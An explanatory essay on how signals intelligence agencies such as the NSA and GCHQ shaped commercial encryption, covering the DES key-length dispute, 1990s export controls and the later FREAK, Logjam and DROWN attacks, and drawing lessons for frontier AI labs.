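# Security agency involvement in private technology firms and its lessons for AI labs

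## Why signals intelligence agencies deal with technology firms

Signals intelligence agencies are state bodies that intercept and decode foreign communications. The best known are the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) in the United Kingdom. Since the 1970s, these agencies have been involved in the encryption that private firms build and sell. They have advised on standards and export licences, pressed for ways to read encrypted messages, tried to limit some research, and helped companies keep foreign spies out. In the past few years, they have begun to deal in similar ways with the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

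### One agency, two missions

The NSA describes its field, cryptology, as covering both signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and in a 2019 flyer it called itself home to America's "codemakers and codebreakers". Its dual mission is to break other people's communications and protect its own country's. The defensive work has always received less attention. *Under the Radar* (Landau 2014) points out that David Kahn's classic history *The Codebreakers* spends fifty pages on the NSA's interception work and ten on its defensive work.

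The Intelligence Services Act 1994 gives GCHQ two jobs. The first is to intercept signals, interfere with equipment and obtain information from encrypted material. The second is to advise on cryptography and the protection of information. GCHQ may give this advice to private organisations or the general public where it thinks that appropriate.

Both missions bring the agencies into contact with private firms. On the defensive side, the US government has no communications network of its own, so its messages travel over commercial ones. By the 1970s, Landau writes, AT&T was sending 70% of its traffic by microwave radio. Anyone with a receiver on a nearby roof can pick up these signals, and Soviet agents did. In that decade the NSA told IBM that Soviet intelligence was systematically listening to its executives on the company's private microwave network. IBM's main offices lay across Long Island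 Sound from a Soviet country house. IBM would have had trouble discovering the interception alone, because picking up a radio signal leaves no trace on the network.

Signals intelligence agencies intercept the communications of foreign targets, who buy many of the same telephones, chips and programs as everyone else. The security of these commercial products therefore affects how much an agency can read.

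An agency's missions of gathering intelligence and protecting domestic computers conflict when its analysts find a flaw in popular software. If they tell the maker, the maker repairs it, but the repair protects every user, including hostile ones. If they say nothing, the agency can use the flaw to get into a target's computers, but hospitals and ministries at home stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. IPCO's *The Equities Process*, a notice from the body that oversees Britain's use of investigatory powers, describes a similar dilemma, in which a flaw can harm British and allied systems but can also help the state prevent a terrorist attack. GCHQ and its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), acknowledged in 2018 that "we do not disclose every vulnerability we find". Both Britain and the United States have a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep secret.

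Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* against splitting GCHQ in two to separate its defensive and intelligence missions. If the defenders left, he said, the rest of the intelligence community would keep hunting for flaws, and the defenders would be less likely to see them or have a say in what happened next. That is a good argument about how the agency works internally, but it does less for a firm that receives the agency's advice and has to guess which mission the advice serves. The firm's worry is reasonable. Landau describes how, during the 2000s, the NSA promoted an algorithm that its own interceptors could break while also working to give the public secure systems.

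### Ciphers, keys and the cost of a search

A cipher, or encryption algorithm, is a method for scrambling a message, and a key is the secret value that the method uses. In the cipher "move every letter forward by *n* places", the instruction is the algorithm and *n* is the key. A 26-letter alphabet allows only 25 useful keys, few enough to try by hand. Serious ciphers scramble messages far more thoroughly and have vastly more keys. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) explains that cryptographers prefer to publish the algorithm so that other people can check it, which leaves the key as the only secret.

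A computer stores a key as a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a key of *k* bits has 2^k possible values. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, and ten extra bits multiply it by 1,024. Someone trying keys one after another will on average find the right one after 2^(k−1) attempts, half the total. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares this to opening a well-made combination lock, where a burglar who cannot hear or feel the mechanism has to dial one combination after another.

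They also priced the burglary. A programmable chip that cost about $400 once mounted on a card could test 30 million keys a second. For a 40-bit key the average search takes 2^39 attempts, roughly 550 billion, so the chip needs about 18,000 seconds, or five hours. A 56-bit key has only 16 more bits, but 2^16 is 65,536, and five hours becomes some 38 years. An attacker can cut the time by buying more chips, or by paying for custom ones. Blaze and colleagues gave these average times at the prices of the day:

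| Attacker's outlay | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000, programmable chips | 12 minutes | 1.5 years |
| $300,000, programmable chips | 24 seconds | 19 days |
| $300,000, custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million, custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one, but an attacker can't feasibly try every 128-bit key. A machine fast enough to try every 56-bit key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

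I think much of the later history follows from this asymmetry.

An agency cannot break a well-designed cipher with a long key by trying every possible key, however much it spends on computers. It needs a shorter key, a copy of the key, a mistake in the product or a mathematical shortcut. A firm or standards body usually has some control over whether these exist.

Outsiders find it especially hard to rule out a shortcut for breaking a cipher. Blaze and colleagues concede that "there is no definitive way to look at a cipher" and tell whether it has one. Confidence comes from years of failed public attempts to break the cipher, and partly from trust in its designer. The worst fear is a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets whoever knows its secret bypass the protection.

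With an ordinary cipher, two parties must share a key before they can talk privately. A shop and a customer who have never met, and whose only link is a line that others can tap, have no safe way to do that. Public-key encryption solves this by giving each recipient two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and knowing the published key gives no practical help in finding the private one. Because the method is slow, programs typically use it to send a short key and then encrypt the message with an ordinary cipher. Public-key systems also need much longer keys than ordinary ciphers, because all the known ones have attacks faster than trying every key.

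Encryption keys also have to be generated. Physical processes produce random bits too slowly for modern traffic, so computers use a random number generator to stretch a short random value into a long stream that should look random. If an eavesdropper can predict the stream, a longer key gives no extra protection. An attacker who can narrow the generator's output to a million possibilities can find a 128-bit key with about as much work as a 20-bit key would normally take.

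Finally, many algorithms contain constants, fixed numbers printed in the specification and copied into every product. Kostyuk and Landau describe a random number generator with two such constants, P and Q. Outsiders cannot feasibly work out the mathematical relation between them, but whoever chose the pair could know it and use it to predict the generator's output.

### How encryption became a commercial product

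Until the 1970s, the NSA dominated cryptography in the United States, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). A small commercial market existed, but the most advanced techniques were classified. Then businesses began to use computers in everyday dealings with customers, and banks in particular needed to protect the data those computers sent. IBM set up a cryptography research group. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian standards body, asked for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data, and a modified IBM design became the Data Encryption Standard in 1977.

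University researchers entered the field at about the same time. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, and Ralph Merkle, a graduate student at the University of California, invented public-key cryptography. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT followed in 1977 with RSA, a system that could encrypt messages and sign them, so that a recipient could check who had sent them. The academics published their work, so other people could build on it. Three GCHQ staff, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, had apparently found the main ideas in the early 1970s, but GCHQ classified the work, did not see its potential and did nothing with it until 1997.

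The near-monopoly on cryptographic knowledge ended in the 1970s, but encryption took another two decades to come into wide use. According to Landau, this was because few people needed it daily until commerce moved onto the Internet in the mid-1990s, and because the US government strongly opposed its use outside government for keeping messages secret. Officials did not object to using cryptography to prove who sent a message or that nobody had altered it.

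### NIST and the means of influence

In 1988 the National Bureau of Standards became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and has no regulatory or intelligence-gathering role. Its encryption standards are mandatory only for federal agencies, and only for systems outside national security. But firms around the world adopt them voluntarily, so a weakness in a NIST standard can affect many systems outside the federal government.

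NIST has never worked on encryption entirely alone. It had no cryptographer on its staff in 1973, so the NSA evaluated the submissions. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave NIST responsibility for civilian federal standards but directed it to draw on NSA advice, and a 1989 memorandum between the agencies set up a working group with three members from each. The group's first task was a standard for digital signatures. NIST wanted RSA, but the NSA did not, because approving it for signatures would also have spread its use for encryption. After 18 meetings in 13 months, two NIST officials complained to their director that "these issues aren't technical, they're policy". The NSA eventually offered its own algorithm. The key length first proposed was too short to be secure, and NIST adopted the algorithm in 1994 with longer keys allowed.

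People disagreed at the time about whether this counts as advice or control. The National Research Council records that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment thought such talks could delay, change or stop a NIST standard without the oversight the law requires, and that officials at both agencies disagreed with that view. In its account of how it develops standards, NIST (2016) acknowledges a possible "tension" between its mission and those of law enforcement and national security agencies. It says it makes its decisions independently and that its technical staff meet with the NSA's every month.

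Agencies can influence firms through more than standards. The NSA also advises the departments that grant export licences, so a firm that wants to sell abroad has reason to design products that will be approved. It has certified products, including more than 400 for the Data Encryption Standard by 1986, and could alarm the banks by announcing that it would stop. Legislators can require access by law, as Congress did in 1994 when it made telephone companies build digital networks that the police could wiretap. Contracts are a gentler influence, because a large government order makes one design worth manufacturing. Intelligence services can even own a firm, as they secretly did with the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG. Agencies can also advise firms, whether to warn them about a real intruder or to nudge them towards a weaker design. They have influence through their staff too. NSA staff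 may help write NIST standards, and the law forbids NIST to publish some of their names.

### From encryption to AI

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Agencies want to protect these labs because foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting" them, according to the NSA (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model. Agencies also want to test models for abilities that could help an attacker. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA wanted access to every model. Finally, agencies want to use the models in their own work. Parts of the NSA were using Anthropic's Mythos 5 until they lost access in June 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA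 lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

A model that can find weaknesses in ciphers matters to both missions of a signals intelligence agency, breaking foreign codes and protecting its own country's communications. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA reportedly asked labs in 2026 to pause some of their research on encryption, though the agency pushed back on those reports.

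Three questions about an agency's involvement matter for both AI labs and makers of cipher machines. The first is what security the involvement actually produced, and for whom. The second is whose interests prevailed when the agency's wishes conflicted with the needs of the firm's customers. Capture occurs when an agency's interests steer the decisions of a firm or standards body at the expense of its users or members. The third is how the dealings affected trust once they became known, because customers who cannot check a product for hidden weaknesses have to rely on the people who made it.

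## The Data Encryption Standard: stronger tables, shorter key

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) grew out of a system for protecting cash machines. In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief could tap the line, record the message that authorised a withdrawal and resend it until the machine was empty. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team that took on the work, describes this origin in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

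The National Bureau of Standards got few replies to its 1973 call for ciphers. It asked again in August 1974, and IBM submitted a cipher. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) puts the number of cryptography researchers outside the NSA at fewer than 50, so the bureau had few people outside the agency to ask for an evaluation. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the bureau published the design for comment in March 1975, held two public workshops in 1976 and issued the standard in 1977.

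Critics were largely right to suspect that the NSA had weakened the cipher by shortening its key, but wrong to suspect that it had also weakened the tables at the cipher's centre.

### What the tables do

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits the 64 bits into two halves and puts them through sixteen rounds. In each round, the cipher takes one half, repeats some of its bits to stretch it from 32 bits to 48, and XORs it with 48 bits picked from the key. XOR (written ⊕) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The cipher then looks the result up in eight tables, shuffles the 32 bits that come out, and XORs them with the other half. Finally, the halves swap places.

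The tables are called S-boxes, short for substitution boxes. Each takes six bits and gives back four. The two outer bits of the input choose a row and the four inner bits choose a column. This is one of the eight:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 14 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
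| **1** | 0 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 14 | 2 | 13 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| **2** | 4 | 1 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 11 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| **3** | 15 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 13 |

For the input 000100, the outer bits 00 give row 0 and the inner bits 0010 give column 2. The entry there is 13, or 1101 in binary.

The S-boxes, which are lookup tables, are the only part of DES that does more than copy, move or XOR bits. Without them, each bit of the encrypted message would be a simple sum of message bits and key bits, and an attacker could find the key by solving simultaneous equations. The cipher's security therefore depends heavily on the numbers in these tables.

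### An attack that IBM already knew

An attacker can't follow one message through DES for long, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. Differential cryptanalysis instead follows the difference between two messages. Suppose bits *a* from one message and *b* from the other reach the same S-box, where the cipher XORs each with the same key bits *k*. The difference between the results is (*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*. The key cancels out, so an attacker who knows the difference between the messages also knows the difference between the two inputs to the S-box.

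The difference between the outputs is less certain, but the attacker can guess it with better than chance odds. In the table above, the inputs 000100 and 110000 differ by 110100, and their outputs, 1101 and 1111, differ by 0010. Of the thirty-two pairs of inputs that differ by 110100, eight give the output difference 0010, so a guess of 0010 is right one time in four. If the sixteen possible output differences were equally common, each would occur in only two of the pairs.

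The attacker links these predictions from one round to the next and gets the target's machine to encrypt a great many pairs of messages with the chosen starting difference. When an encrypted pair has the predicted final difference, the predictions for all the rounds were probably correct, and the attacker can work backward to find some of the key bits.

IBM's designers made the attacker's bets as unlikely to succeed as they could. One of the rules Coppersmith lists was that no output difference could turn up for more than eight of the 32 pairs. Another was that changing one input bit had to change at least two output bits, so that differences would spread to more boxes and force the attacker to place more bets. The best line of attack left open involves three neighbouring boxes in every second round, with chances of 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32, or about 1 in 234 combined. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir,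 who published the attack in the early 1990s, found ways to skip the bets in some of the first and last rounds, but the pattern still has to hold for twelve rounds, six of which require these bets. Since 234^6 is about 1.6 × 10^14, the attacker needs roughly that many chosen messages, which amounts to more than a million gigabytes encrypted on the target's own machine.

Biham and Shamir had been working on differential cryptanalysis since 1988. The IBM team knew of it by 1974 and called it the "T attack". Biham and Shamir note in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith revealed this shortly before their book went to the publisher.

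It is unclear how much credit the NSA deserves. Coppersmith describes the rules as IBM's and says only that the agency gave technical advice. The National Research Council thought that some changes the NSA suggested had strengthened the cipher against this attack. Walter Tuchman of IBM told a 1976 workshop that the company had accidentally used classified design principles and learned this when it sought approval to export the cipher. Whichever account is right, the NSA knew that the S-boxes resisted an attack unknown to the public and allowed them to remain in the cipher.

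IBM's rules for the tables gave only partial protection against linear cryptanalysis, a related method that Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. It needs less text and doesn't require the attacker to choose that text. Coppersmith did not recall the team considering the stronger rule that would have helped more, but he still judged the attack much harder to carry out than trying every key.

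### Fifty-six bits

IBM's original design had a 128-bit key, according to the National Research Council. By the time the company was working with the NSA, the figure under discussion was 64 bits. In *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards*, Bernstein quotes a once-secret history that Thomas R. Johnson wrote for the NSA. According to that history, the agency tried to bring IBM down from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. Going from 64 bits to 56 cut the number of keys an attacker would have to search by a factor of 256. Going to 48 would have cut it by another factor of 256.

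Whitfield Diffie of Stanford guessed something like this before he saw the design. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls hearing over dinner in 1974 that an IBM cipher was about to become a national standard. He reasoned that the NSA would not want a standard it couldn't break, but would get "a terrible black eye" if it endorsed a weak one and people found out. When the design appeared in 1975, he thought the key length was the NSA's solution, since searching for a key would be hard but not impossible. He first estimated that a $650 million machine could do it in a week. His June 1977 paper with Martin Hellman lowered the estimate to $20 million and a day.

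Their machine would have had a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond. At 10^12 keys a second, it could have tried every possible key in 20 hours and would have found the right one in 10 hours on average. They estimated the cost at about $5,000 per key found.

The bureau had already held a workshop on the question in August 1976. *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (Meissner, 1976) records that the participants estimated the cost of several designs of their own. The table compares two of them with Diffie and Hellman's machine and an estimate that Tuchman gave at a second workshop in September.

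| Estimate | Cost | Time to search | Ready by | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman | $20 million | 20 hours | technology of the day | not given |
| Workshop, a million chips | $72 million | 20 hours | 1990 | 10–20% |
| Workshop, 20 smaller machines | $13.5 million | 3 months | 1982 | 60% |
| Tuchman, IBM | about $200 million | 1 day | 1981 at the earliest | "very low" |

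The bureau's summary put the price of a one-day search at tens of millions of dollars and said that no such machine could be running before 1990. It left out the third row, although a foreign government might have been willing to wait three months for a bank's key if the bank seldom changed it. Officials also said that a search would take 17,000 years on the bureau's existing equipment, which was roughly true of a single device not designed for the job.

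Chip makers raised practical objections to a longer key too, saying that DES already filled the largest chip they could produce and that a longer key might delay the standard by one or two years. Diffie answered that only about a fifth of the circuitry depended on the key. At the September workshop the mathematicians agreed, with some vigorous dissent, that 56 bits was acceptable and 64 would have been better. They said 48 bits, the length the NSA had wanted, would have been unacceptable.

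The Senate then investigated this, along with complaints that the NSA was pressuring academic cryptographers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had indirectly assisted with the S-boxes. It also found that the agency had not tampered with the design and that IBM had made all the decisions. Most of the scientists consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years. The full study was classified, so outsiders could not check how the committee had reached these findings. The summary matches Johnson's account that the NSA wanted a shorter key, but it does not mention 48 bits.

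### The machine of 1998

Twenty-one years after the standard came out, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to find DES keys. The group wanted to disprove official claims that reading a single DES message would take months on a multimillion-dollar network of computers. Its machine was an ordinary PC attached to a large array of custom chips, built in less than a year for less than $250,000. In July 1998 the EFF entered a public contest to find a DES key and won in 56 hours.

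Each chip held 24 search units. The builders' *DES Key Search Project* page counts more than 37,000 units running when the key turned up, testing over 92 billion keys a second between them. The EFF's own press release says 88 billion. Taking 9 × 10^10 as a round figure, the time for a full search is:

2^56 ≈ 7.2 × 10^16 keys

7.2 × 10^16 ÷ (9 × 10^10 keys per second) ≈ 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days

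An average search would take a little over four and a half days, half the time needed to try every key. The EFF was lucky to find the key in 56 hours, which is enough time to try only about a quarter of the keys. The same machine would have needed about six and a half years to try every 64-bit key and under an hour to try every 48-bit key.

Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Twofish Encryption Algorithm* (1998) called the predictions of the 1970s and later "dead-on", which overstates their accuracy. Diffie and Hellman had expected the price of their machine to fall to $200,000 within ten years. It took twice that long, and the machine built by then was about eleven times slower than the one they had proposed. They were right that small organisations would eventually be able to afford one, and the government was slow to admit it. The EFF claimed only to have built the first *unclassified* machine of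 its kind, so secret ones may have existed earlier.

By then the five to ten years were long over, but DES was still widely used. Banks used it for electronic transfers, and a December 1997 survey cited by the EFF found it in 466 American encryption products and 281 foreign ones. Users could get more security by encrypting three times with different keys, and many did until a new standard with longer keys arrived in 2001.

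### Help, sabotage or a compromise

Richard George, who served on one of the NSA's evaluation teams in the 1970s, has defended the agency's work as honest help. In Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), he says the aim was to make DES as strong as possible because the US government and American banks were going to use it. He adds that nobody planned for a longer key because nobody expected DES to last so long. The S-boxes support his account, as does the NSA's advice to the Federal Reserve Board to use DES for transferring funds. But the NSA also asked for a key 65,536 times easier to search than the one on offer, which contradicts the claim that it wanted the strongest possible cipher.

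Bernstein calls it sabotage. He points to a passage in Johnson's history where Johnson asks whether a public standard could withstand everything except a massive search, yet remain "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature". Johnson adds that a single dominant standard might drive out competing ciphers and leave the NSA with fewer to worry about. The passage is strong evidence that people at the agency saw the attraction of a weak standard, but it only poses a question, some twenty years later, and doesn't show that anyone ordered one. The S-boxes are also evidence against full sabotage. If the agency had cared only about reading DES traffic, it could have pressed for S-boxes that were vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis, and outsiders would probably not have noticed until about 1990.

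A compromise between the NSA's two missions explains more of the evidence. A mathematical shortcut takes little computing to use once found, and a Soviet mathematician might find it as easily as an American one. Searching 2^56 keys takes little cleverness, but in 1977 it would have cost tens of millions of dollars. A cipher with good tables and a short key would therefore protect American banks from almost everyone except a few rich governments, including the US government. The protection would also weaken as chips became cheaper, leaving the banks more exposed.

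Outsiders in the 1970s had no good way to choose between these explanations. The bureau had published the whole algorithm, but Tuchman said that the NSA had asked IBM to keep quiet about the design principles and the attacks it had tried. The workshop's chairman, Julian Bigelow, thought this hardly mattered, since anyone could read the algorithm. John Scantlin of Lexar disagreed, saying that the company's staff knew "how the algorithm works, but not why it works". Lexar was considering using DES to transfer large sums of money.

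Lexar had found odd regularities in the S-boxes and feared that they hid a backdoor. Someone who had never heard of differential cryptanalysis would struggle to tell a pattern that blocks an attack from one that lets an attacker in. The NSA replied in June 1977 that the structure was interesting and that no weakness had been found. This was true, but an agency hiding a backdoor would have written the same thing. Outsiders faced the same problem years later with the unexplained seed numbers used to generate the NSA's elliptic curves.

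IBM's design rules for the S-boxes would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers, and Coppersmith says IBM withheld them for this reason after talks with the NSA. The agency could not prove that it had left the S-boxes strong without showing other countries how to break ciphers with weaker ones. There was no such reason to hide the bargaining over the key length. Yet in 1979 the NSA's director called the charge that the agency had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". The design rules stayed secret for about twenty years, and the NSA's push for a 48-bit key stayed secret for more than thirty.

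## Export controls on encryption and the flaws they left behind

While the NSA was helping to set a cipher standard for American banks, US law treated encryption as a weapon. The State Department's Munitions List covered any device or program "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", so anyone selling one abroad needed an arms exporter's licence. Firms could sell any encryption they liked within the US, but the export controls still weakened the software Americans used. They also left code in web servers that attackers could still exploit in 2016.

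### Getting a licence

Until 1983 every export of an encryption product needed its own licence from the State Department. Later changes moved some products to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, which was much easier for firms. As the National Research Council explains, Commerce reviewed a product once and had to decide within 120 days. It also had to consider whether foreigners could buy something similar elsewhere, and a judge could review its decision. The State Department had no deadline and could refuse a licence on grounds as general as the national interest, and no court could review the refusal.

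Firms therefore designed their products to qualify for the Commerce list. Products meant only for banking could use encryption of any strength. A 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association limited mass-market software to 40-bit keys, used with either of two ciphers from RSA Data Security. If a program used a public-key system to exchange those keys, the public key could have at most 512 bits. The State Department tested each product by sending the firm some data and a key and checking the encrypted result. It published the detailed conditions in a departmental newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment.

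The NSA had what the National Research Council calls "a strong advisory role" at both departments, and it lent a staff member to the State Department's licensing office. It also offered to discuss designs with firms early and to sign confidentiality agreements. The agency usually dealt with a formal application within a few weeks, but only because it had already agreed with the firm on how the product had to change. Those talks took months, which firms counted as part of the wait. The NSA would not promise a licence for a product that did not yet exist, and the reasons for a refusal could be classified. One company was still waiting after more than a year for permission to use its own software with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had predicted a "rubber-stamp" approval.

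This system was meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and, according to the National Research Council, to let the government monitor and influence what firms developed. Licensing gave the NSA detailed knowledge of commercial products and a say in their design, without a contract or a share in the company. The State Department and the NSA also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption if customers could plug in their own. One large vendor told the council's committee that it avoided building its software in separable modules, in case it was denied an export licence because of an internal connection between them.

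The committee found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA could easily read anything it allowed out of the country. The committee pointed out that, by this reasoning, no limit the agency accepted could satisfy its critics.

### What forty bits were worth

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, broke a message protected by the exportable, 40-bit version of Netscape's encryption. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and found the key in eight days. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate did the same, also in eight days, on a single $83,000 graphics computer that tried about 830,000 keys a second. For three key lengths, the table compares the time that computer would have needed to try every key with the time needed by the machine that the Electronic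 Frontier Foundation built to break DES in 1998.

| Key length | Number of keys | Student's computer, 1996 | DES-breaking machine, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^25 years | about 10^20 years |

The 512-bit limit on RSA keys allowed less security than the number suggests. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA key in 1999.

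### Why Americans got the weak version

About half the sales of American information technology firms were to foreign customers. Writing a second version of a program with a different key length cost little, but marketing and supporting two versions cost much more. Many firms therefore sold the same product everywhere, in a version that would pass export review.

Netscape made two versions of its web browser. The one in shops could use 128-bit keys, but the one on the Internet was limited to 40 bits because foreigners could download it too. Downloading was easier, so most American users had the weaker browser. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace if they knew and cared enough to. The FBI told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products within the United States.

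American companies were also exposed abroad. Intruders at a multinational's customer support office in China apparently copied its paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, and the export rules made it hard to install strong encryption there.

### Zimmermann, Bernstein and the end of the controls

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991. It encrypted email with keys much longer than the export limits allowed, and copies soon spread abroad over the Internet. In 1993 federal investigators began examining whether he had exported a munition without a licence.

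It was unclear what would have counted as exporting PGP. If an American put a program on an American server and a foreigner downloaded it, the law did not specify which of them had exported it. The committee could find no formal document that settled the matter, but it did find a 1994 State Department letter suggesting that someone could post encryption software if its directory's name changed every few minutes and a notice reserved the software for users in the United States and Canada. Prosecutors closed the Zimmermann case in January 1996 without bringing charges, so no court ruled on the question. By then PGP was available around the world.

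Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who later described the DES key length as sabotage, challenged the rules in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it. A federal district court agreed, as did a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court in May 1999. The appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's victory therefore never became binding precedent, though it added to the pressure on the government.

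Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council for advice. According to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*, the council's 1996 report concluded that arms control law was a poor way to regulate encryption in a society that depended on secure information. The council wanted the government to loosen the controls gradually rather than abolish them, starting by making 56-bit DES products easy to export. It also warned, according to Tech Monitor, that foreign competitors would step in if American firms could not meet demand.

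The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government relaxed its controls in stages. In late 1996 the president moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and eased the rules for banks and for products that allowed someone else to recover the key. In 1998, the year a machine broke DES, the administration relaxed the controls on 56-bit products. In September 1999 it announced that firms would be able to export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, except in countries it classed as terrorist. The new rules took effect in January 2000.

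### How FREAK revived a 1990s key

Web browsers protect their connections with TLS, a protocol that grew out of Netscape's SSL. At the start of a connection, the browser offers a list of encryption methods and the server picks one. Designers wrote the early versions of the protocol while the export controls were in force, so the list included deliberately weak "export" methods. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) describes FREAK, an attack that could force a connection to use one of these methods, which the researchers disclosed in March 2015.

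In a normal RSA connection, the server sends a certificate containing its long public key. The browser encrypts a secret with that key, and both sides use the secret to calculate the keys for the rest of the connection. In the export version, the server also sends a temporary 512-bit public key, signed with its long-term private key, and the browser encrypts the secret with the short key instead. The attacker must be able to intercept and change the traffic, for example by controlling a Wi-Fi network.

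1. The browser offers to use ordinary RSA. The attacker changes the offer to export RSA before passing it to the server.
2. The server accepts export RSA. The attacker changes its answer back to ordinary RSA, so the browser sees the reply it expected.
3. The server sends its certificate and the signed 512-bit key, and the attacker forwards both. The browser should reject the short key, since it never asked for one. Many browsers had a bug that made them use it.
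4. The browser encrypts its secret with the short key. The attacker, who has factored that key, decrypts the secret and calculates the keys for the conversation.
5. Each side sends a check value based on all the messages it has seen, which should reveal any tampering. The attacker now has the keys needed to forge these values, and can read and alter everything that follows.

Factoring a key takes hours, far longer than a browser will wait. But generating an RSA key takes some computing, so many servers made one temporary key and reused it until they restarted, often days later. An attacker could fetch the key, factor it and then intercept connections for as long as the server kept using it. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put the price of factoring a key at $100.

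The vulnerable browsers included Safari, Internet Explorer and the standard Android browser. The vulnerable websites included those of the White House, the tax authority and the NSA, as well as the FBI's page for crime tips, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015).

### Logjam, DROWN and the number of exposed servers

Fixing the browser bug stopped FREAK, but the export methods made two more attacks possible within a year. Logjam used the export version of Diffie–Hellman, another way for strangers to agree on a key. It worked even on browsers that followed the protocol correctly. The server's signature did not cover which method the server had chosen, so the browser could not tell that a short key came from an export exchange.

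Most of the work in breaking Diffie–Hellman depends only on a large prime number, and many servers use the same one. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) spent a week of computing on each of the two most common 512-bit primes. They could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Of the popular sites that still accepted the export method, 92% used one of those two primes.

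DROWN, an attack disclosed in March 2016, exploited SSLv2, a protocol from 1995 that modern browsers no longer used. SSLv2's export ciphers sent all but 40 bits of each key unencrypted. An attacker recorded a modern connection, then sent altered copies of its encrypted secret to a server that still accepted SSLv2 and had the same RSA key. By trying all 2^40 possibilities for the key behind each reply, the attacker could gradually work out the secret. Adrian found that 17% of web servers accepted SSLv2 but 33% were vulnerable, because many others shared a key with a server that accepted it, often one that handled email.

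The table combines the FREAK scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) with the figures for Logjam and DROWN. "Trusted" servers are those whose certificates browsers accept.

| Attack and date | Top million sites | Trusted web servers | All web servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, 3 March 2015 | 9.6% | 36.7% | 26.3% |
| FREAK, 10 March 2015 | 8.5% | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| Logjam, early 2015 | 8.4% | 3.4% | not given |
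| DROWN, 1 March 2016 | 25% | 22% | 33% |
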